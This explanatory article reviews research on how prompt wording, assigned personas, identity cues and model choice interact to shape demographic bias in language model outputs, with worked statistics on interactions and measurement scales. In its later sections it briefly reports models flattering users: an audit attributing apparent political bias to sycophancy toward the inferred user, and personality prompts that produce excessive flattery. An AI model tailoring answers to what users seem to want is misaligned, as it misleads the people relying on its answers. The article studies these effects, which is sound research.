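# How prompts, personas and model choice combine to bias language model outputs

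## What it means for biases to add up or interact

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People use these models to answer questions, draft letters, simulate survey respondents and sort job applications. Many studies have found that the models' answers often treat or describe groups of people differently. Much of this research varies one factor at a time, such as the wording of the request, the race of the person it describes, or the model. In ordinary use, all of these factors are present at once, and the bias of a particular combination can be larger or smaller than the separate tests suggest, or even run in the opposite direction.

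### Wording, persona and base model

A company might use a language model as a hiring assistant. A recruiter types an instruction and pastes in a job advertisement and a candidate's profile, and the assistant recommends for or against an interview. Three factors shape the recommendation. The first is the wording of the prompt, including the instruction and everything pasted around it. The second is the persona, a description of a person. A prompt may assign a persona to the model ("you are an experienced recruiter"), attribute one to the user, or give the model one to judge, as with the candidate here. The persona cue, the way the prompt signals an identity, may be an explicit label, a name or a conversation history. The third is the base model, the underlying model that produces the answer, apart from any persona or instruction added to it.

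Changing the prompt can be enough to create a racial gap in how models treat job candidates. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that leading commercial models treated Black and White candidates almost alike when the prompt was simple and included a warning against discrimination. When a description of the employer from Meta's public careers page was added, the same models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates.

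Changing the model can also reverse the direction of a bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models the same prompt and the same 24,024 pairs of applications, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The gap ranged from 2.12 points in favour of White names, with GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, to 3.01 points in favour of Black names, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2024. Because they used only one prompt, we can't tell from their results whether another wording would rank the models differently.

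How biased a model appears in these figures also depends on what "bias" means. It can mean a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups, where the unbiased value is zero, or a systematic departure of the model's answers from a stated human reference. Gao and colleagues modelled their design on a field experiment at 108 large American firms, where human employers favoured White names by 1.6 points. GPT-5.4-mini does best against the zero standard, with a gap of 0.14 points that the researchers could not distinguish from zero. But it is about 1.7 points away from the human employers, and the closest match to them is GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the panel that clearly disadvantaged Black applicants. A firm screening applicants presumably wants a gap of zero, while an economist using the model to simulate employers wants a gap that matches theirs.

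"Combining models" is also ambiguous. It can mean swapping one model for another under a fixed prompt, as Gao and colleagues did, or joining several models in one system where they exchange messages and influence one another's answers. *From Single to Societal* (2025) studies the second kind of system. The researchers first measured how accurately models with different personas, each working alone, answered difficult science questions. They then attributed the persona bias in their later experiments to the exchanges between models. Such exchanges are interactions in the everyday sense, but biases can interact in the statistical sense even when the models never communicate.

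### Main effects and interactions

Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates had set out the statistical vocabulary by 1935, for agricultural trials, as Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues recount in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026). A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen settings of several factors. With two factors that each have two settings there are four cells: neither change, the first only, the second only, and both. The experimenter can therefore measure the effect of the first change twice, once without the second and once with it. The main effect is the average of these two results, and the interaction is the difference between them:

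I = Y(both) − Y(first only) − Y(second only) + Y(neither)

where Y is the average outcome in a cell. When I is zero the two effects simply add.

Suppose an auditor tries a new prompt wording and an assigned persona on two models. Let Y be the gap, in percentage points, between the interview rates of two groups of applicants.

| Invented data | Baseline | New wording | Persona | Both | Addition predicts | I |
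|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 | −4 |

In both models, the baseline gap is 2 points, the wording alone adds 2 and the persona alone adds 3. If these effects simply added up, the wording and persona together would produce a gap of 7. In Model A the gap is 12, so the interaction is I = 12 − 4 − 5 + 2 = +5. In Model B it is 3, so I = −4. An auditor who tested the baseline, the wording and the persona only separately would conclude that the two models were identical.

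The three-way interaction is the difference between the two-way interactions, here 5 − (−4) = 9. It measures how much the interaction between wording and persona depends on the model. Averaged over the two models, that interaction is only 0.5, which suggests that the effects of wording and persona almost add up, although this is true of neither model. Main effects can mislead in the same way. In Model B, the wording widens the gap by 2 points without the persona and narrows it by 2 points with it, so its main effect is zero. This example is extreme. Designers of experiments usually expect main effects and two-way interactions to dominate, but whether they do in language models has to be tested.

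A main effect also depends on how often each setting occurs. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (Zhao and Ding, 2021) defines it as a weighted average of the separate effects, and shows that the choice of weights matters whenever I is not zero. With equal weights, the wording in Model A has a main effect of (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5 points. If only one request in ten carries the persona, the average over requests is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5 points. The claim "this wording adds 4.5 points of bias" therefore depends on the mix of uses as well as the wording.

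The size of a two-way interaction can also differ by a factor of two between papers, depending on how they define it. Yates halved the contrast, partly so that experimenters could estimate main effects and interactions with equal precision. Under his convention, Model A's interaction is 2.5 and the three-way interaction is 2.25. Zhao and Ding do not halve the two-way contrast, and neither does the formula above.

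Under any convention, calculating an interaction requires a result from the condition in which both factors change. Fisher complained that a series of single-factor experiments sheds "no light whatever" on interactions, and his complaint applies to many bias audits. The 18 main conditions in *BiAxisBias* (2026), an evaluation of bias in language models, change one factor at a time. To look for interactions, the researchers therefore needed a separate grid of 24 combinations of task, perspective, role and sentiment, with data from seven models.

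A study of hiring shows how easily the contrast can be misread. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small models rate, from 1 to 10, how well a job suited a candidate labelled male or female. The advertisements used either "agentic" language (competitive, decisive) or "communal" language (collaborative, supportive). The mean score for women was 6.72 under agentic wording and 7.53 under communal wording; for men it was 6.85 and 7.11. The contrast is the change for women minus the change for men, or (7.53 − 6.72) − (7.11 − 6.85) = 0.55 points. Most of it comes from women's 0.42-point lead under communal wording rather than their 0.13-point deficit under agentic wording, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe it as a penalty that agentic language imposes on women. They also tested the two changes separately and found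 only the change for women significant, which does not establish that the changes differ from each other.

In a second task, the prompt assigned the models a male or female job-seeker persona, and they rated their interest in the same advertisements. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that the stereotype effect largely disappeared. It did for the female personas, whose scores barely moved, but the contrast is still about 0.35 points because the male personas' scores now fell under communal wording.

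Y is a score in these experiments but a gap between two groups in the invented example. Anything that changes the gap is an interaction with group membership when the scores are analyzed individually, and Model A's +5 would then count as a three-way interaction. Two papers can therefore both use "interaction" correctly for effects of different orders.

### Why the measurement scale matters

Whether effects add depends on the units used to measure them. Suppose one change raises a model's rejection rate for a group from 10% to 20%, and another raises it from 10% to 30%. These are increases of 10 and 20 percentage points, so if the effects add in those units, the two changes together will raise the rate to 40%.

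Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, adds effects in log-odds instead. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the rate, so adding effects in log-odds means multiplying the odds. The first change multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 1/9 to 1/4, and the second multiplies them by about 3.86, from 1/9 to 3/7. Together they give odds of 1/9 × 2.25 × 3.86, or about 0.96, which is a rate of about 49%. A third option is to multiply the rates themselves. The first change doubles the rate and the second triples it, so the predicted rate is 60%. An observed rate of 49% is thus a positive interaction of 9 percentage points, no interaction in log-odds, and a negative interaction in ratios of rates.

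In real data, the combined effect of two factors can be larger than addition predicts but smaller than multiplication predicts. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives a lung cancer risk of 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only, and 4.5% with both. The combined risk is about 3 percentage points higher than addition predicts, but the joint risk ratio is 0.78 times the product of the separate ones. If both factors have any effect and there is no interaction on one of these scales, there must be one on the other. Reporting "an interaction" without giving the scale therefore conveys almost no information.

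VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales, but prefer differences in rates when the question is how many people an intervention would affect. That is usually the question with a hiring assistant, and percentage points convert directly into numbers of applicants. Log-odds may still better describe how the influences combine inside the model.

### Four patterns

Compound bias is the total bias from a combination of factors, whether their separate biases add or interact. Nonlinear bias is a narrower term for bias that differs from the sum of the separate biases or does not grow in proportion as a factor increases. Compound bias includes plain addition, amplification, cancellation or reversal, and disproportionate response.

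When biases simply add, I is close to zero on the stated scale, and testing each factor separately predicts the combined effect. Walwyn and colleagues cite a well-known example from medicine, a trial in which 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither, and the effects on vascular deaths appeared to add. In language models, Kitahara and Yamaguchi found no evidence that race and gender interacted when they combined the two in job-seeker personas, though that result is evidence against an interaction only if the sample was large enough to detect one. Biases that only add can still do harm, as in the invented example, where addition would produce a gap of 7 points although no separate test had shown more than 5.

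Amplification means that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, as in Model A. It is hard to establish. Karvonen and Marks found that the gap created by the company description disappeared when models had to reason step by step before deciding, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That return would be amplification if the selectivity instruction had little effect without the company description, and simple addition if the instruction produced the same gap by itself.

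When step-by-step reasoning removes the gap, one change cancels the effect of another. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's results on race show a less obvious cancellation. When advertisements switched from inclusive language to phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", the mean recruiter score fell from 8.45 to 6.25 for Black candidates and from 7.16 to 6.16 for White candidates. The researchers call this a penalty on non-White candidates, and the drop was much larger for Black candidates. But Black candidates had started 1.29 points ahead, so the larger drop nearly closed the gap, leaving them 0.09 points ahead.

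Sometimes the direction of a bias reverses from one model to another. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, sent models requests for advice in Spanish that were identical except for the opening Chilean name, which signalled high or low social status. On employment questions, GPT-4o mini's replies were 0.48 standard deviations more positive in tone towards high-status names, while Qwen-2.5-7B's were 0.37 standard deviations more positive towards low-status names. An average over the two models would be near zero, much as in the invented example.

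A single factor can produce a disproportionate response, where doubling the factor does not double its effect. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, pushed models towards personas such as "psychopathy" by placing up to 128 example answers in the prompt and by adding a vector to the models' internal activations. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an answer that matched the persona rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. A formula that adds the two influences in log-odds predicted held-out results closely, with an average correlation of 0.98.

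Effects that simply add in log-odds can therefore look abrupt in percentages. Equal steps of 2 in log-odds take a rate from 0.7% to 4.7%, then to 27%, 73% and 95%. If two changes each lift the rate from 0.7% to 4.7% and their effects add in log-odds, together they would lift it to 27%. An auditor who tested them one at a time might have dismissed both as minor.

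## How the wording of a prompt changes measured bias

A language model processes a prompt as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for each possible next token. If a researcher asks a model to fill in a questionnaire as a particular person, the sequence contains the description of the person, an instruction, the questionnaire item and a set of answer symbols. The researcher wants the answer to depend on the person and the item, but the instruction and the answer symbols can also change it.

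Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined what happens inside small models when two prompts mean the same thing. A model represents each prompt as a long vector of numbers, which its layers transform one after another. To a first approximation, the two prompts' log-probabilities for a given next token can differ by at most

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δh‖

where Δh is the difference between the two vectors and the gradient measures how steeply the log-probability changes as the vector changes. If the layers pulled equivalent prompts together, Δh would shrink towards zero and the predictions would have to agree. In Llama-3.2-3B, the size of Δh instead grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. A high ceiling permits a difference without causing one, so a second experiment is better evidence: when Liu and Chu forced Δh to zero at a chosen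 layer, the models became less sensitive to wording.

They also combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets. In nine of eleven models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. This probably overstates the effect on answers, because a template that raises the scores of all the options equally doesn't change which one the model chooses. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters.

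### Personality tests with equivalent prompts

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured how much equivalent wordings matter when a prompt assigns a persona to the model. They gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using five personas, one of them a 28-year-old DIY enthusiast who likes street photography and yoga. They then prepared five versions of each of four other components:

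- the wording of the persona;
- the task instruction;
- the wording of the item, such as "Is talkative" or "Has a lot to say";
- the answer symbols (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5).

The five components have five versions each, which combine to make 3,125 prompts for each item and model. Only a change of persona should change the answer. Schwager and colleagues call any shift caused by the other four components a prompt artifact.

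For each prompt, the study recorded how the model divided its probability among the five answer symbols at the point where the answer begins. It compared these distributions using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the number of steps it moves on the scale. Suppose a model puts all its probability on 4 under one prompt and splits it evenly between 4 and 5 under another. Half the probability has to move one step, so the distance is 0.5. If the split were between 4 and 1, half would have to move three steps, for a distance of 1.5. The distance can be large even when the average answer stays the same. For example, going from everything on 3 to an even split between 1 and 5 gives a distance of 2.

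Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved answers on the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item test of broad personality traits, by an average of between 0.50 points (Ministral-3-3B) and 1.05 points (Qwen3-0.6B) on a five-point scale. The average was between 0.50 and 0.72 for eleven of the 13 models. For 12 of the 13, rewording moved answers further on the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to wording. On the Big Five test, the average shift fell from 0.82 to 0.58 between the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but rose from 0.50 to 0.59 between the 3-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter Ministral models.

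In almost all the models, changing the task instruction or the answer symbols affected the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and the Llama models to the symbols. Insensitivity to wording can also be a bad sign. Llama-3.2-1B's answers hardly changed with some of the rewordings, but they hardly changed with the persona either, which suggests that much of the prompt had little effect on the model.

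To compare the artifacts with the effect of the persona, Schwager and colleagues calculated how much of the variation each component explains:

R²(k) = (SS_total − SS_within k) / SS_total

SS_total is based on the squared distances between all pairs of prompts, and SS_within k on only those pairs that share the same version of component k, with each sum scaled by the number of prompts in it. If the instruction matters a great deal, prompts with the same instruction produce similar answers, SS_within is small and R² is high. The artifact share of explained variation (ASV) is then

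ASV = artifact R² / (artifact R² + persona R²)

where the artifact R² is the sum for the four components that should not matter. For example, if the persona explained 10% of the variation and the other four explained 12%, 8%, 3% and 2%, the ASV would be 25/35, or about 71%.

For most models, the ASV was above 50% on most items of the Big Five test. The persona's share grew with model size, but some items still had an ASV above 50% at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item in most models had an ASV between 80% and 100%.

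Exceeding the 50% threshold is less serious than it sounds, because the ASV compares the combined effect of four artifacts with the effect of the persona alone. If all five components had equal effects, the ASV would be 80%, and adding another artifact to the design would raise it further. The Short Dark Triad results are bad even by that standard, since an ASV of 80% or more means that the average artifact mattered at least as much as the persona. But the ASV also depends on how much the personas differ in the traits being tested. You can't tell much about whether someone manipulates people from a description of their yoga and photography, and Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that more informative personas might have had a stronger effect.

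Some of the versions treated as equivalent may also differ in meaning. One rewording of the DIY enthusiast persona turns a habit of putting off financial reviews into "financial struggles" and "economic pressure". This can't explain much of the result, because persona wording was one of the least influential components. A more serious problem is that one instruction uses liking to spend time with others as its example, which could influence answers about sociability.

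In the invented example, the five components together explain only 35% of the variation. Large parts of the variation in the study were also unexplained. Schwager and colleagues attribute the remainder to interactions between components, which they did not break down. Noise is not the reason, because reading probabilities directly involves no random sampling.

That omission matters when bias means a gap between groups, because wording can change the gap only if it interacts with the persona. The displacement figures therefore show that a persona's scores are unstable, but not how unstable a comparison between two personas would be.

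### Changing the place, year and audience

In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) changed the setting of a prompt rather than its phrasing. They started from StereoSet, an older benchmark in which each item offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated option. They added a premise before each item to specify a country, a year, a style of speaking (direct, conversational or gossip) and whether the observer was similar to the person addressed. The model then chose the option that "most people would consider typical".

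In the full design, Basu and Chakraborty combined 12 countries, five years, three styles and two kinds of observer into 360 settings, which they applied to 50 items and six models. The table gives the results for items that ask for a completion within a sentence. The first column of figures shows how often the model chose the stereotype overall, and the others show changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change distinguishable from zero.

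| Model | Stereotype chosen | Gossip minus direct | Dissimilar minus similar observer | 1990 minus 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 71.5% | +4.0* | +1.8 | +3.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.9% | +4.1* | +0.1 | +5.1* |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 70.3% | +3.1* | +13.3* | +6.4* |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 72.3% | +7.0* | +3.0 | +9.1* |
| Grok 4.1 | 77.7% | +1.0 | +11.7* | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.5% | +4.8* | +3.2* | +4.9* |

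Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks last in the first column, although the observer made almost no difference to its answers. DeepSeek v3.2 has the lowest overall rate and the largest observer effect.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested eight models on all 4,229 StereoSet items, using a smaller set of 72 settings. The effect of the year replicated best, with all eight models choosing more stereotypes for 1990 than for 2030, by 1.5 to 8 points. The effect on Grok's sentence completions was 2.6 points in both experiments, but only the experiment on all items had enough data to distinguish it from zero. Grok's observer effect on the same type of item did not replicate, going from +11.7 points to −0.7. DeepSeek was not in the experiment on all items, so its 13-point effect, the largest in the study, was measured on only 50 items.

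Gossip wording raised the stereotype rate in Claude, Gemini, Grok and MiMo V2 Flash, but on sentence completions it lowered the rate by 2.6 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 2.1 in Mistral 7B and 1.5 in Llama 3.3 70B. The results for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are weak evidence of a reversal, because these models chose the stereotype on only 37% and 36% of completions, close to the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. Llama 3.3 70B chose it 61% of the time, so its smaller reversal is harder to dismiss.

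Basu and Chakraborty found that three models had stereotype rates 3 to 17 points lower when prompts included a setting than when they gave no place or year. The biggest drop was in Llama 3.1 8B, where the longer prompt may simply have pushed the model towards guessing.

Changing the year in a prompt alters what the question means, unlike changing "A–E" to "1–5". Some stereotypes probably were more widely accepted in 1990, so a model that reports them as more typical of that year may be right. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that they are measuring judgements of typicality, and they had no human answers for comparison. Their location results also come from English prompts that mention a country, so they don't measure how people there think.

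The exploratory examples of decisions have the same problem. When Claude Haiku predicted which of three families a typical loan officer would approve, it always chose the Muellers for a bank in California in 1970 and always the Patels for a credit union in Dearborn, Michigan, in 2024. The place, year and type of lender all changed at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Predicting that lenders discriminated in 1970 is also different from recommending that they discriminate.

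### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring artifact?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. Some scoring programs require an exact format, so "Fifty years" earns only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". Others compare the probabilities of the answer options without having the model write a reply. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Where a strict scoring method was available, they compared it with a second language model that judged whether each reply matched the correct answer.

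Changing the scoring method sometimes made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point, and the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, it was 0.96 with either method because the strict scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions.

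A judge model's verdicts can change with the wording of its own prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a test in which two judge models chose the better of two responses under two equivalent instructions. One model chose the same response both times on only eight of ten questions, and the other on seven. But the test was small, and its task was harder than that of Hua and colleagues' judge, which was given the correct answer and agreed closely with human annotators.

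Their human check also shows that an average can stay stable while individual answers change, which would matter to a job applicant whose result depended on the template. On 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right, and on GPQA Diamond the figure was 48%. *BiAxisBias* likewise found that rewording a question changed more individual answers than repeating it did (10.5% against 6.3%).

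Hua and colleagues' remedy cannot be applied directly to *The Unsampled Truth*, because a personality test has no correct answers for a judge to check, but their criticism of probability scoring still applies. According to *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that the option with the highest first-token probability often differs from the answer the model writes out, and that written answers are less sensitive to rewording.

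*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test. It used personas based on real American and German survey respondents, and varied the order of the answer options and whether they were labelled with letters or numbers. It measured how well a model's answers agreed across these versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

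| Method of obtaining the answer | Models of 7–8 billion parameters | Models of 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Model must output one valid option | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the model then classifies | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Much of the apparent sensitivity to answer format therefore comes from reading first-token probabilities, especially in the larger models. But for models the size of many in *The Unsampled Truth*, the better methods still reached only about 0.5.

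Schwager and colleagues partly address the concern that a model's first token may not match its answer. Some models gave a third of their probability to tokens that were not valid answers, which could have distorted the results. Qwen3-8B gave such tokens only 0.1%, yet its answers still moved by an average of 0.63 steps on the Big Five test. Because almost all of its probability was on the answer symbols, its first token was effectively its answer, so a mismatch between the two can't explain the movement in that model. Schwager and colleagues leave open whether the model would have been steadier if it had been free to write a longer reply.

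The scoring objection mostly doesn't apply to *Contextual StereoSet*. The models it tested wrote out the number of an option, and at least 99% of the replies were valid, so strict matching discarded almost nothing. Forcing the models to choose an option can still affect the measured bias.

The answer format a prompt asks for can change which model looks most biased. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three small models the same 360 questions about gender stereotypes in three formats. Mistral-7B was the most biased with multiple-choice answers and the least biased with free text. On agreement scales, strongly stereotypical and strongly counter-stereotypical answers to ambiguous questions cancelled out, leaving averages near zero. In free text, the models more often avoided choosing between the man and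 the woman.

Merzlyakova and colleagues conclude that the formats measure different behaviours, and that the right one depends on how people will use the model. For a hiring assistant that must output "interview" or "reject", a forced choice is the realistic test. Free text is not a neutral measure of a model's true bias. Some of the drop in measured bias may come from the scoring, because the model that labelled the free-text replies put refusals, hedges and off-topic answers in the same "unknown" category.

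Even with better scoring, more capable models are still sensitive to how a prompt is written. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. Extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy from 78.6% to 72.2%, and typos lowered GPT-5's from 74.0% to 64.7%. Paraphrasing, which is closer to what Hua and colleagues tested, lowered Claude's accuracy by at most 0.4 points and GPT-5's by up to 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and the scoring program accepted only answers inside a particular tag, so formatting failures could account for some of the losses.

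*Brittlebench*, which measures accuracy rather than bias, tested prompt changes both singly and in pairs. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than single changes did. Reversing the order of the changes in a pair could also substantially change the result.

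## How an assigned persona changes a model's answers

Researchers use the word "persona" for a role the model plays ("you are a retired nurse"), a description of the user ("I am a retired nurse"), and a description of someone the model is judging ("the applicant is a retired nurse"). A change in the model's answer means something different in each case.

| Route | Typical use | What it means if the persona changes the answer |
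|---|---|---|
| The model plays the persona | Simulating survey respondents | Change is the purpose. It is a bias if the answers differ from those of real people like the persona. |
| The user has the persona | Personalized advice | Change can be useful if the attribute matters to the question. Otherwise it is a bias. |
| The model judges the persona | Screening job applicants | Change is usually a bias, because equally qualified applicants should get the same result. |

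### Why results from one route do not carry over

The three routes probably draw on different patterns in a model's training data: how members of a group write, how people write to them, and how people write about them. A model could reproduce one of these well and another badly.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) measured how well models play personas by prompting them to answer a survey in place of people. On average, the share of personas choosing a position differed by 29 percentage points from the share in the matching human group. Where one human group favoured a position more than another, the personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and tied in ten. The personas simulated the groups poorly, but these results don't show whether the same model would give members of those groups worse advice or reject their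 job applications.

In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's hiring study, communal wording raised the scores that models gave female candidates but had little effect when the same models played female job-seekers.

A persona can also change how a model answers questions about the persona's own social group. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) had seven models play 162 personas while answering BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. A typical question says that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting and asks which of them was the secretary, when the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Eighteen of the personas belonged to groups that appear in the benchmark, and all 18 ranked better for bias against their own group than for bias overall. But five of them also ranked last out of 193 prompts for accuracy on questions about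 their own group, so the models may have overcorrected in that group's favour. An audit of how a model answers questions about Muslims, for example, may therefore not hold once a developer assigns the model a persona.

To check for the prompt sensitivity described in the previous section, that study had the models play 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as well as the 162 personas. The paraphrases produced less variation than the personas in every model and on every dataset, so rewording alone doesn't explain the persona effects.

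The user's identity can change how a model describes other people. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models which of 50 groups the user belonged to, then asked for 200 words about each of those groups. They put the user's identity either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which is text a developer places before the conversation and users don't normally see. A classifier scored how negative each description was.

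When the user's message stated the user's identity, the scores depended mainly on which group the model was describing. Moving the identity to the system prompt made them depend mainly on who the user was. For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". Its description was neutral when the same identity was in the user's message.

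These conditions differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt also instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. Some of the effect that Neumann and colleagues attribute to position may come from that extra instruction. Models, mostly the smaller ones, also sometimes treated the user's persona as their own. For example, some replies to users with a chronic condition began "As someone living with a chronic condition".

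### The default perspective

Studies of personas usually compare them with a prompt that contains no persona, but a model given such a prompt still answers from a particular perspective. After learning to predict text, chat models are trained further to answer as a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared this assistant character with 275 roles in three open models. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activations over its in-character answers, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. The default assistant was only 3% of the range from the consultant end, but it was in intermediate positions on the other leading directions. The roles closest to it included "generalist", "interpreter" and "synthesizer".

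Those labels describe a job but don't specify whose social perspective the assistant takes. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, tried to infer this perspective in five small models. In 100 scenarios, each model played one character replying to another, with and without a stated identity for each character. They took the identity that changed the reply least to be closest to the default. For the character the model played, this was able-bodied in all five models, middle-aged, native-born and atheist in four each, and White and centrist in three each. The abstract also describes the default as male, but this held only for the character the model addressed. For the character it played, male and female tied at two models each.

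The reasoning behind this method is open to doubt. People seldom describe anyone as "able-bodied" or "average-looking", and such words may change a reply very little because they carry little information. Replies closer to the default were also not necessarily better. In all five models, a judge model rated male characters lowest of the gender groups and atheists lowest of the religion groups.

A more direct test is to have a model invent people and check their demographics. According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), when given only personality-test answers, Llama-3.2-3B made every person male and Llama-3.1-70B made 78% male.

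Models may also make assumptions about the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) attributes some apparent political bias to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In a follow-up experiment, six models answered 30 highly partisan survey questions with and without a statement about the user, and the researchers measured how far the answers were from those of Democrats. Users who claimed to be students doing homework got almost the same answers as users who gave no identity. Those who claimed to be retirees or "ordinary Americans" got answers slightly further from the Democrats'. All these shifts were small compared with the effect of a partisan cue. An audit without a persona may therefore measure how a model answers one plausible kind of user, rather than opinions it would express to anyone.

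### One persona, six cues

A persona can also reach a model through different cues. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) studied personas attributed to the user. They used ten, each with a single attribute: one of three genders, four racial or ethnic groups, or three age ranges. They signalled each persona in six ways:

- a typical name, placed in the system prompt or in the user's message;
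- an explicit statement of the attribute, also in either place;
- an earlier conversation, written either by a real person from the group or by a model imitating one.

Seven models then answered 1,666 questions from eight tasks, such as deciding whether the user should see a doctor, what salary the user should receive and who was at fault in a personal dispute. With repetitions, this produced more than ten million answers.

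The results under any two cues had a rank correlation between 0.91 and 0.96, compared with 0.68 to 0.88 between models. The cue could still have affected the gender gap, because a high correlation can come almost entirely from differences between the questions. Suppose that under both cues, men get a "yes" to five questions 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. On every question, women get a "yes" 3 percentage points more often than men under one cue and 3 points less often under the other. The rank correlation between the two cues is still 0.94, although the gender gap has reversed.

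Weeber and colleagues' conclusions about bias changed with the cue that signaled the user's identity. For each cue, they looked for differences by gender, race and age on each of the eight tasks, making 24 comparisons. They found significant differences in one comparison when the system prompt gave the user's name, in nine when the cue was a real conversation, and in 20 when the user's message stated the attribute. Only two of the nine differences found with real conversations appeared in exactly the same form with any other cue.

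Counts of significant results can exaggerate such contrasts, because one of two similar gaps may be significant while the other is not. Changes in direction are stronger evidence. Results were often higher for Black users than for White users when a conversation implied the user's race, but the pattern reversed on personal disputes and political writing when the prompt stated race explicitly. Age affected some kinds of advice only when the prompt stated it. Models then recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users and told them to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often.

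Some of the advice may be reasonable because older people have more health problems, but doctors had checked that the medical questions had the same correct answer for everyone. Even where age should matter, it is hard to justify a difference in answers that depends on how the model gets information about the user's age.

Real conversations are the most realistic of the six cues, but Weeber and colleagues used only five for each persona and did not control their topics. A difference between Black and White users could therefore come from the particular conversations used rather than from race. Names are easy to control, but no name reliably signals that someone is non-binary, and non-binary users were the group that most often got different answers when the prompt was explicit.

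Weeber and colleagues also found that personas had more effect in the user's message than in the system prompt, which contradicts Neumann and colleagues. The results may differ because Neumann and colleagues' system prompt included an instruction to stay true to the persona, while one of Weeber and colleagues' system cues only stated the user's gender.

Gao and colleagues also used only one cue in their hiring audit, signalling race through names alone. Weeber and colleagues' findings are a reason to repeat that audit with other cues, but they don't show what the result would be, because the persona in a hiring audit describes the applicant rather than the user.

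### Personality prompts as a debiasing method

If a persona can make a model's answers more biased, a kind persona might make them fairer. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested this idea in *The Illusion of Debiasing*. They describe earlier support for it from Shuo Wang and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that models playing very agreeable or very honest and humble characters scored lower on measures of bias and toxicity. Shuo Wang and colleagues suggested personality prompts as a low-effort safety measure, but warned that some of the improvement in tone was excessive flattery.

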